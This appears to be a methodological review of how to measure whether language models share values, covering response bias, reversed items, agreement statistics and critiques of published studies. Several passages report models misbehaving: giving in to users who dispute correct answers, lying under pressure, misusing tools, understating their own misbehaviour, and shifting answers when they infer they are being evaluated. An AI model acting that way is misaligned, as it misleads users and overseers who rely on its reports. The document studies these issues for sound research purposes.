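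Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. A survey with no reversed statements may therefore show false agreement between two models with the same bias, or a false difference between two with opposite biases. Once the researchers separated out the bias, the models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. This is weak evidence that they share a moderate personality, because a model that always gives the same answer also lands exactly on the midpoint.

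Reversed items also show that Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, can be misleading. Alpha is high when answers to different items on the same scale rise and fall together. Across 29 personality and risk measures, models' answers had an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items. On balanced scales, the answers hardly moved together, and alpha even turned negative. A high alpha on a value survey with few or no reversed items may therefore only show that each model's bias is consistent.

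Bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, it declined only weakly with size. The commercial models had less bias, and their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about double it on openness and extraversion. The study covered personality and risk, so the 81–90% figure may not apply to questions about values, but the results are still a good reason to include reversed statements in a value survey.

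### Agreement, misreading and the flattering answer

The evidence is mixed on whether acquiescence explains why models agree with opposing statements. Meyer and colleagues reject it as a general explanation because it would push every model towards agreement, and many of the models they tested leaned towards disagreement.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an October study of models that stand in for human survey respondents, suggests a different cause. Every model tested separated ordinary from reversed statements less sharply than people do. For most of them, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the excess agreement came mainly from the reversed statements, and their answers to ordinary statements were closer to human ones. General acquiescence should raise agreement with both kinds, so the researchers conclude that a tendency to misread reversed or negated statements explains the pattern better.

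The two explanations require different corrections. Suppose a model answers 4 to a statement and 4 to its reverse. If the model agrees with everything, neither answer measures its view, and dropping the reversed statement would leave a false score of 4. If it understood the first statement but misread the second, 4 may be the right score, and averaging in the reversed statement wrongly lowers it to 3. The model could then appear to differ from another model that has the same view but read both statements correctly.

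Researchers can test whether negation causes a model to contradict itself by writing the reversed statement both with and without "not". If the contradiction disappears when "People should drop old customs" replaces "People should not keep up old customs", the model probably had trouble with the negation. Meyer and colleagues found that leaving out the negated items hardly changed their correlations, so negation cannot explain most of the bias in their data. A model may still misjudge a reversed statement that contains no "not".

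Reversing statements will not detect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good. A model with this bias will agree that it helps others and disagree that it ignores them, so its answers will be consistent. If several models answer this way, their value profiles will be similar, and reversing the statements will not remove the similarity. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, reported this bias in a wide range of models on personality surveys. They varied how many questions a model saw and concluded that models can infer when someone is evaluating them.

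Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability cannot explain their results, because it would appear in their estimates as a trait and not as response bias. This is a good argument about the differences between models but is less conclusive about their similarities, since a flattering shift of the same size in every model would not add to the differences. The clustering near the midpoint suggests that any shared shift was small. But in the main personality test, each model saw one item at a time, so it may have had little reason to infer that it was being evaluated. A survey that puts all its questions in one prompt could produce a larger shift.

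### Asking about AI assistants in general

Changing whom the question is about makes social desirability bias easier to detect. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what models say they would do with what they actually do. They tested nine models from six developers on nine sets of behavioural tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

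Each test had many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject. They then asked the model to predict its own rate and, in a matched question, the rate of "capable AI agents in general". Predictions scored well if they correlated with the model's measured rates across conditions.

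When the models received only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, compared with 0.16 for their predictions about AI agents in general. Describing the situation as a conflict between the model's own stated values gave a correlation of only 0.09. When the models received the exact test questions, the correlations were 0.24 for themselves and 0.28 for AI agents in general, a difference small enough to be chance. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better than any of these, with a correlation of 0.53, and didn't require asking that model any questions.

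Some models denied that they would misbehave, so the low figure of 0.04 doesn't necessarily mean that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every subject, and a constant prediction counts as a correlation of zero. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when given only the description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

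Denial can produce false agreement. If two models both say they would never give in, their self-reports match, even if one gives in much more often than the other.

Models can also look alike without denying anything. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a common picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants, and that ordinary training does not reward a model for tracking how it differs from that picture. When models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

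Suppose each model's description of itself is the sum of a common picture, which varies across questions with variance $g$, and a part of its own with variance $e$, unrelated to the common picture or to the other model. The correlation between two models' descriptions is then

$$\frac{g}{g+e}$$

With $g = 9$ and $e = 1$, the correlation is 0.9. The formula does not include the models' behaviour, so the correlation would be just as high if the models behaved quite differently from one another. Models sometimes do behave differently, as Blandfort and Pawar found on two sets of tests that required a model to follow a company's policies while using tools. Much of the measurable variation in those tests was specific to the model.

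In value surveys, the problem is greatest for items that require a self-description, such as whether a person who values tradition is "very much like me". A model can respond to a policy statement, such as "The death penalty is never justified", without describing itself. The study also found that some predictions contained a small amount of model-specific information that the other models' behaviour could not explain. Its comparison of large and small models was too imprecise to rule out somewhat better self-reports from the large ones.

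A researcher can check a value survey by asking each question about both "you" and "AI assistants in general". If model X's answers about itself match model Y's answers about assistants in general as well as they match Y's answers about itself, the agreement contains little that is specific to either model. Both models might in fact be typical assistants, so the researcher has to compare their self-reports with measured behaviour to find out.

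### A minimum set of variants

The set below suits a survey of rated statements. The numbers are rules of thumb.

| Version of each item | Number | Sign of false agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1 | None by itself |
| Paraphrases that a person has checked for meaning | 3 | Models match less when each receives a different wording |
| Original wording in a new layout | 1 | Models match less when each receives a different layout |
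| Reversed statement, without "not" where possible | 1 | Both models agree with the statement and its reverse |
| Paraphrase of the reversed statement | 1 | The contradiction appears with this wording too |
| Question about AI assistants in general | 1 | Answers about "you" match the other model's generic answers equally well |

These eight versions, each with the answer scale in both directions, require 16 requests per item. A survey of 100 items takes 1,600 requests per model, or 32,000 for 20 models. The researcher can skip the last version for items that do not ask for a self-description. Choices between two acceptable outcomes have no reversed statement, so the researcher should swap the options instead.

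Reversing the answer scale does not replace reversing the statements. When Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale on every item, the apparent consistency of the models' answers still depended on how many statements were worded in each direction. They suggest that reversing the scale on only half the items might work, but have not tested this.

The original wording should stay in the set, because paraphrasing can introduce its own problems. *GYROval* cites work by Nguyen and Ahmad in which returning to the original survey wording made their least stable item noticeably steadier.

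Researchers can measure the effect of a shared wording by comparing two models' answers when both receive the same version and again when each receives a different one. If the answers match on 85% of items in the first case and 70% in the second, about 15 points of the agreement depend on sharing the wording, provided the paraphrases mean the same thing. If agreement is low in both cases, averaging each model's answers over the wordings before comparing them makes a false difference less likely. In the earlier example with uncorrelated effects of 5 points, averaging over four wordings halves the random variation in the gap, from 7.1 to about 3.5 points.

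Studies should report the lowest and highest agreement across the versions as well as the average. They should calculate agreement separately for the reversed items and show each model's response bias beside its value profile, because two models that agree with every statement will still match after the scores are balanced.

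## Measuring agreement against a fair baseline

A figure such as "85% agreement" means little without an estimate of how often two unrelated models would agree on the same survey, even after a researcher has balanced the options and the wording. The fair baseline depends on the statistic, because each common statistic leaves something out.

### Five statistics and what they leave out

| Statistic | Formula | What it leaves out |
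|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | $P_o$ = matching answers / questions | How often the models would match anyway |
| Cohen's kappa | $\kappa = \dfrac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$, with $P_e = \sum_k m_1(k)\,m_2(k)$ | Any general leaning that the models share |
| Profile correlation | $r = \dfrac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$ | The level and spread of the scores |
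| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \sum_i y_i^2}}$ | The overall size of the scores |
| Distance between distributions | $\dfrac{1}{\lvert Q\rvert}\sum_q \dfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_1(k)-p_2(k)\rvert$ | Whether either distribution expresses a preference |

Here $m_1(k)$ is the share of all the first model's answers that fall in category $k$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' scores on value $i$, and $p_1(k)$ is the first model's probability for option $k$ on question $q$.

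Kappa is the fraction of the possible improvement over chance agreement that the models achieve. If two models each answer "yes" to 90% of questions, they will match on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.5. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two models sorted other models' responses into "erasure" and "acknowledgment" and agreed on 97% of them. Kappa was only 0.60, because about 95% of the responses belonged to one category.

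The basic form of kappa counts all mismatches equally. For answers on an ordered scale, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) weighted each mismatch by the square of its size, so a two-step mismatch counts four times as much as a one-step mismatch.

A correlation compares only the shape of two profiles, so two models correlate perfectly even if one rates every value a point higher than the other. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found a similar pattern when models graded programming work. Comparisons involving Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4.1 nano rarely had a kappa above 0.30, yet the rank correlations were still positive. The models partly agreed on which assignments were better but gave them different grades.

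Cosine similarity can be badly misleading on rating scales because all the scores are positive. Suppose one model rates three values 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5. Their priorities are reversed and their correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 46/50, or 0.92. Subtracting each model's average from its ratings first makes the cosine equal to the correlation.

The distance in the table is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It does not depend on how far the probability moves along the scale, unlike the Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues used.

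### One label bias and five verdicts

Suppose two models have no preferences and each picks A on 80% of two-option questions, whatever A stands for. Each picks B on the rest, independently of the other model. Their shared bias makes them appear to agree much more on some statistics than on others.

| Statistic | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement, one shared order | 68% | The models are fairly similar |
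| Kappa on the letters | 0 | The models are unrelated |
| Kappa on the outcomes, with one shared shuffled order | 0.36 | The models are somewhat similar |
| Distance after averaging both orders | 0 | The models are identical |
| Correlation after averaging both orders | Undefined | None |

The models match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Kappa on the letters is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 68%. But researchers usually record which outcome a model chose rather than which letter. If they shuffle the options, each model chooses each kind of outcome half the time, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. Kappa therefore removes false agreement caused by label bias only if researchers calculate it on the labels.

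After counterbalancing, both models average 0.5 on every question, so the distance between them is 0 and the correlation is undefined (0/0). In a real survey, sampling variation would move the averages slightly away from 0.5, and the software would return a correlation that reflects only this noise.

Kappa can also hide real agreement. Suppose two models choose the more benevolent option on 95% of questions, whichever order the options appear in, and their exceptions are unrelated. They match on 90.5% of questions, which is also the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Their shared preference is still real, because it survives the change of order.

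### Adjusting for right answers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a related problem on exam questions. Accurate models agree often because they are both right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81%. To remove this agreement, the researchers defined a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as kappa but different terms. For questions with $n$ options,

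$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q\sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The first term is the probability that the models give the same answer if each draws from its own distribution. In the second term, $\bar p$ is the average probability a model assigns to the correct option. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also found that judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. This bias could affect the scoring of free-text answers about values.

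Researchers cannot apply CAPA directly to value surveys, because the questions have no correct option. They can still compute $c_{\text{obs}}$ and combine it with kappa's chance term, calculated from each model's average probability for each category. Goel and colleagues describe this probabilistic kappa but reject it for exams, and their example shows why a value researcher might prefer it. One model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answers are A and B, respectively. CAPA is 0.21, while probabilistic kappa is 0.01.

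On an exam, the low kappa doesn't reflect both models' lean towards the same wrong answer on the second question. In a value survey, a constant lean towards A is usually an artifact, so a score near zero is appropriate.

Another way to remove agreement on the truth is to look only at questions that both models get wrong. In one of the two collections of results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices. But a random baseline ignores each model's preference for particular answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) preserved that preference by shuffling the models' wrong answers among the questions. Some wrong answers also attract almost every model, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)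 estimated a separate baseline for each question from all the other models. Value researchers can use the last two baselines without needing correct answers.

### When two unstable models count as agreeing

The definition of agreement can matter as much as the formula. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight models which direction a machine-learning project should pursue next. Each of the 80 questions described a project and its results and offered two directions, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each model answered every question with the directions in both orders, and it chose the authors' direction twice, chose the alternative twice, or changed its choice with the order.

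Trehan and Chopra count two models as agreeing if they are in the same state, even when both are unstable. By this definition, two models that always answer "A" would agree on all 80 questions without expressing a single preference. The 28 pairs of models agreed on 61.9% of questions on average, ranging from 51.2% to 80.0%. Trehan and Chopra's published counts are detailed enough to calculate agreement in other ways.

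| Definition of agreement | Average over the 28 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same state, including both unstable | 61.9% |
| Same stable choice, as a share of all questions | 57.1% |
| Same choice if each model saw one randomly chosen order | 73.6% |
| Same stable choice, as a share of questions where both models were stable | 85.3% |

Cases where both models were unstable count as agreement, but they contribute only 4.8 percentage points to the published 61.9%. Counting instability this way lowers agreement more than it raises it, because a stable model and an unstable one count as disagreeing. If the two models' results were unrelated, they would still agree on about 40% of questions, so the published figure corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.36. Where both models were stable, chance agreement is about 57% and kappa is about 0.65. This higher kappa excludes a third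 of the comparisons, probably including many of the closest choices.

The ranking of pairs can change too. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with Qwen3 Max on 56.2% of questions and with Gemini 3 Pro on only 51.2%. But the Qwen figure includes the 10% of questions on which Haiku and Qwen were both unstable. Where both models in a pair were stable, Haiku matched Qwen on 37 of 44 questions (84%) and Gemini on 39 of 45 (87%).

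Trehan and Chopra claim that models share some preferences that the authors do not. The best evidence is that pairs of models both chose the alternative in both orders on 15.6% of questions, compared with about 7% if their choices had been unrelated. The questions could still explain this agreement, since some alternatives may have been better.

A pilot with ten people provides a second baseline. They answered some of the questions, each in one random order. Two people who answered the same question chose the same direction about 63% of the time, compared with 73.6% for two models under the same conditions. The models therefore look somewhat more alike than people do, but the human figure comes from only 95 answers to 23 of the 80 questions. Trehan and Chopra do not compare people with models directly.

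### How unreliable answers hide similarity

Random error makes two models look less alike than they are. To see by how much, treat each measured score as a stable part $T$ plus an error $E$ that changes from one measurement to the next. Reliability is then the stable share of the variance:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(T+E)}$$

If the two models' errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they increase the variance of the scores but not the covariance between models. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives

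$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If the true correlation is 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.32 when both reliabilities are 0.4, and 0.76 when both are 0.95. A new generation of models could therefore seem to have converged when they had only become more consistent. This is one possible explanation for why Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar scores.

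A researcher can correct an observed correlation for unreliable measurement by dividing it by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. This also magnifies any uncertainty. If both reliabilities are 0.4, a margin of error of 0.1 becomes 0.25.

The correction can do harm if the models share an artifact, such as a tendency to choose the last option. Their errors then have a correlation of their own, $r_E$, and

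$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2} + r_E\sqrt{(1-R_1)(1-R_2)}$$

If the true correlation is 0, both reliabilities are 0.4 and the errors correlate at 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.30. All of it is false agreement, and the usual correction for reliability would raise it to 0.75. Researchers should therefore balance the presentation before applying this correction.

They also need a reliability figure to correct with, and few studies provide one. *GYROval* reviewed 14 instruments for measuring the values of language models and found that only three reported a reliability statistic. Repeating the same prompt is not enough to estimate reliability. *GYROval* cites a calculation by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. At that rate, unlimited repeats would bring it to about 0.366, so nearly all the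 unreliability came from sources other than variation between repeats.

A better method is to split the wordings and option orders into two balanced halves, calculate each model's scores from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at $h$, the average of both has a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75.

Unreliable answers from individual models don't explain every disagreement between models. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models labelled song themes in two rounds. The models consistently agreed less with one another than each agreed with itself across rounds, which suggests that they interpreted some lyrics differently.

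### Why almost any two value profiles correlate

Two profiles of Schwartz's ten values often correlate highly because most people rank the values in a similar order. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) combined data from many countries into one general ranking and found that 83% of their samples correlated with it at 0.80 or more. They concluded that a group's ranking can only be interpreted correctly by comparing it with this norm.

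If two profiles correlate with the general ranking at $a$ and $b$ and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at $ab$. Two profiles that each correlate with the general ranking at 0.9 will correlate with each other at 0.81. Models' profiles can correlate this strongly even when the models are not describing themselves. In *Value Faces* (2026), twelve models rated the values that people expressed in conversations, and the models' average profiles had a mean rank correlation of 0.81.

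Ten values are also very few data points. If the values were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from about 0.34 to 0.95.

Three baselines help, and each one addresses a different question.

**Shuffled items.** The researcher compares one model's answer to a question with another model's answer to a randomly chosen question from the same collection. Any similarity that remains comes from general tendencies. Chetvergov and colleagues used this method within single models, comparing the values in responses that a model rated highly with the values in its own free answer. Cosine similarity was higher for matching situations than for shuffled ones in all 18 configurations they could test, but the median difference was only 0.070, so most of the similarity was not specific to the situation. Like kappa, shuffling has the drawback of also removing any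 general preference that two models really share.

A researcher can compare the correlations between models with those between individual people who took the same questionnaire. Country averages are a poor substitute because averaging cancels individual differences. If two people's answers typically correlate at 0.4, the averages of two groups of 100 people from the same population will correlate at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/100), or about 0.99. A person's single questionnaire, on the other hand, contains more random error than a model's average over many prompts, which lowers the correlations between people. Correcting both sets of correlations for reliability makes the comparison fairer.

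A second human sample also shows how high a score can realistically go. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a second sample of people reached 0.99 on the part of the score that compares distributions of answers, and no language model exceeded 0.90. But on two other parts, two samples of 100 people matched each other at only 0.56 and 0.53, so a model could score higher than real people without imitating them better.

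**Centred profiles.** Personality researchers distinguish the part of a profile that follows the average person from the part that is distinctive. Two people may look alike only because both are typical, so *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracted the average score on each item before correlating partners' profiles. Suppose people on average rate four values as shown below.

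| Value | Average person | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Self-direction | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The models' profiles correlate at 0.89. Subtracting the human average from both profiles changes the correlation to −1, because X is above that average exactly where Y is below it.

The choice of average changes what the result means. Subtracting the human average shows whether models differ from people in the same direction. Subtracting the average of the models under study shows which pairs are unusually close, but not whether the models as a group are alike. Their deviations from that average must add up to zero on every value, so if the deviations are about equally large, the average correlation among $n$ models must be about $-1/(n-1)$ however similar the models are, or −0.11 for ten models.

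Centring may also leave some social desirability bias in the scores. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* describes how measures of similarity can partly reflect how favourable the profiles are. Subtracting the human average removes the amount of bias typical of people. If models' answers are more biased towards favourable self-descriptions than people's are, the excess remains and looks like a distinctive value that the models share.

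### Which statistic to report

| Claim | Statistic | Baseline or check to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The models give the same answers | Percentage agreement on choices that survive a change of order | Bounds that include the questions without a stable choice |
| The models agree on particular questions beyond their general leanings | Kappa, with squared weights for ordered scales | Agreement after shuffling the questions |
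| The models distribute their answers alike | Average distance between distributions | Each model's distance from an even split and from its own second run |
| The models rank values in the same order | Rank correlation between profiles | Correlations between individual people |
| The models share values that set them apart from people | Correlation after subtracting the human average | The same correlation for pairs of individual people |
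| Two models are closer than most | Correlation after subtracting the average of all the models | $-1/(n-1)$ |
| Newer models are more alike than older ones | Correlation corrected for reliability | The uncorrected correlation and both groups' reliabilities |

Each figure needs a margin of error. *LLMs as survey respondents* calculated its margins by resampling whole respondents, since one person's answers are not independent. When comparing two models, the researcher should resample whole questions, so that if 100 questions are asked 20 times each, the margin of error reflects 100 questions rather than 2,000 answers.

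## Checking published findings that models share values

Three studies make broad claims about the values language models share. Mazeika and colleagues report that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports nearly identical value profiles for ten leading models, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports a narrow core of values among 106. Each study guarded against some elicitation artifacts but not others. The checks described so far support part of each claim, though usually less than the headline suggests.

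### Preferences that become more alike with scale

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". A model read two outcomes and had to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and ran each prompt ten times. To limit the number of prompts, they used only some of the possible pairs, mostly those in which the two outcomes still had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons.

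They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, to each language model's choices. It assumes that the value placed on an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $m_x$, with variance $s_x^2$. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, the researcher divides the gap between their means by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

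The predicted chance of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If $x$ has mean 1, $y$ has mean 0 and each has variance 0.5, the language model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time. The software finds the means and variances that best fit the observed choices and uses the means as the model's utilities.

The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models and arranged the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Similarity rose with exam score. The spread of utilities among models with neighbouring exam scores fell. The paper presents both results as charts and gives no figures for them in the text, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size. (The text also puts the number of models at 23, while an appendix lists 33.)

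Cosine similarity can overstate agreement when all the scores are positive, but that is unlikely here because the utilities ran from about −3 to 3.

Presenting both orders keeps a preference for the letter A from being mistaken for a preference for an outcome, whether or not the model chooses A out of indifference. The researchers also repeated the survey in seven languages, with typos and altered punctuation, with rephrased questions, with labels such as Red and Blue instead of A and B, and after long extracts from software projects. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But these tests cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which come from one developer, and they compare each model only with itself. They make it unlikely that a particular wording produced GPT-4o's ranking. A researcher would have to give GPT-4o and Claude different wordings to find out how much of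 the similarity between them depends on a shared wording.

The paper contains other evidence that the format does not force models to agree. The researchers told a language model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. All the simulations used the same format and scoring, so the method does not guarantee a high correlation. However, a model playing a politician has less reason to give answers that look good. None of the paper's controls would detect any shared habit of giving such answers when models speak for themselves.

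The choice of outcomes leaves more room for doubt. Almost any model that understands the sentences will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. Suppose that half the outcomes are good, with a mean utility of 1, and half are bad, with a mean of −1. Within each half, two models' utilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated. The models share only the distinction between good and bad, yet their utilities correlate at

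$$\frac{1}{1+0.5^2} = 0.8$$

This agreement is real, but most people would show it too. It could also increase with scale simply because larger models understand the outcomes better. The paper's robustness tests don't address this because their baseline is random utilities, and any model that can tell a gift from a disaster will do better than random numbers.

A separate analysis of 150 American policy proposals partly answers the objection, because people disagree about such policies. The researchers plotted models and simulated politicians along the two directions in which their utilities differed most. Most models appeared close together. But a language model may exaggerate the differences between the politicians it imitates, which would stretch the chart's scale and make the models look closer together than they are.

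Greater reliability could also produce part of the trend. In the paper, larger models are more decisive and less often have circular preferences (choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$), with fewer than 1% of sampled triples circular in the largest models. Because random inconsistency lowers measured similarity, small models with the same underlying preferences could look different. Correcting for reliability would show how much of the trend remains. The correction would change little for a model like GPT-4o, whose utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. Reliability is therefore unlikely to explain the similarity among the most capable models, but some of the apparent differences among small models may be false.

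### The same preferences in a different task

People often use models for tasks such as drafting an article, where a preference measured with a bare question may not hold. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility survey with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. The outcomes concerned human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events and the model's own survival. Each model chose between outcomes when asked the bare question and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, ten times per order, in each of the five settings, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

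| Measure of change between contexts | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rank correlation over all 50 outcomes | 0.96 |
| Average movement of an outcome in the ranking | 2.5 places |
| Outcomes whose rank differed significantly between two given contexts | 21.9% |
| Outcomes whose rank differed significantly between at least two of the five contexts | 60.8% |
| Typical change in the ratio of two utilities between two contexts | 1.55 times |
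| Typical gap between the largest and smallest ratio over five contexts | 2.47 times |

The paper's summary gives the 60.8% and the 2.47, but both figures grow with the number of contexts. Five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome has ten chances to show a difference. The 21.9% and the 1.55 are more useful for comparing one context with another.

The broad ranking is therefore largely stable across contexts, and most changes are among outcomes of the same kind. Rankings of human-life outcomes, such as preventing one death in each of seven world regions, had an average correlation of 0.88 between contexts. For Qwen3 30B, the correlation fell to 0.42 between the two least similar contexts. Some reordering is expected when outcomes are nearly equal in value, since a small shift can swap two of them. But about 24% of the human-life comparisons changed by a statistically significant amount,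 so random variation can't explain all the changes. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

These results cast more doubt on Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates than on their main finding. They reported, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To obtain such figures, they fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good:

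$$U(N) = a\ln N + b \qquad\text{so that}\qquad N = e^{(U-b)/a}$$

Because $N$ depends exponentially on utility, a small change in utility can produce a large change in $N$. If $a$ is 0.5, lowering $b$ by 0.35 doubles the number of lives needed to reach the same utility. Two models with almost the same utilities could therefore falsely appear to value lives very differently. Trhlik and colleagues instead define "exchange rate" as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero, so their figures don't translate directly into numbers of lives. Their ratios become unstable when the lower utility is close to zero. But even when they always divided by the utility of one million or 100 million dollars, the ratios varied about twofold across the five contexts.

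Models' answers can change with context and still resemble each other, if they all change in the same way. Trhlik and colleagues found this when they asked the same five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. Every model favoured Global South countries more when writing a video script and Global North countries more when answering the bare question. Overall, though, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models favoured the Global South on the subjective traits, while the two Llama models did not.

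For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of the country comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. The 5% figure is about what chance would produce. A model can therefore pass the usual robustness tests and still answer differently in use. The study focuses on changes within each model, but other researchers could use its public dataset of more than 1.2 million choices to calculate how closely the models match one another in each context.

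### Ten models with almost identical profiles

*Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026) started from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's basic values. The researchers arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. Five models from American companies and five from Chinese companies chose one action per question, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value.

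The models also answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire. A group of 47 Americans took both tests, with about 107 of the advice questions each.

| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models, advice questions | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Two models, questionnaire | Above 0.85, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.70 with the others |
| Two people, either test | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Average model and average person, advice questions | 0.99 |
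| Average model and average person, questionnaire | 0.91 |
| Questionnaire and advice questions, models | 0.32 |
| Questionnaire and advice questions, people | 0.41 |

The study ruled out several simple explanations. It averaged the results over five wordings of each prompt, which changed the advice profiles by only about 2.5%. Raising the temperature made no significant difference for the four models tested. On the questionnaire, each model's Chinese and English profiles correlated at 0.954 or higher, so using English is unlikely to explain the similarity there.

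Two models can have value profiles that correlate at 1.00 and still answer many questions differently. Suppose every question offers the same four options, and each model independently chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The models will match on only about 30% of the questions ($0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2$). But over 15,000 questions, their random differences average out and their value profiles become almost identical. The study's central result concerns how often models choose each value overall. To learn whether they give the same advice to the same person, researchers would have to compare the answers question by question.

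The number of questions also affects the contrast with people. Suppose the rates at which people choose different values have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A value chosen about 10% of the time has a sampling error of about 2.9 points over 107 questions and 0.2 points over 15,000. Two people with identical priorities would then correlate at only about 0.66, while two identical models would correlate above 0.99. Sampling error this large is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so people probably do differ more than the models, but part of the difference comes from the number of questions. A fairer comparison would score each model on the same short sets of questions that the people answered.

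The options may also push every respondent towards the same values. In one question, a separated mother objects that her son's father plans to take the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. She could use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted, or propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed. The meeting is probably better advice, whichever value it represents. If the actions written for some values are usually more sensible, any competent adviser will choose them more often, and the resulting value profile will partly reflect how the options were written.

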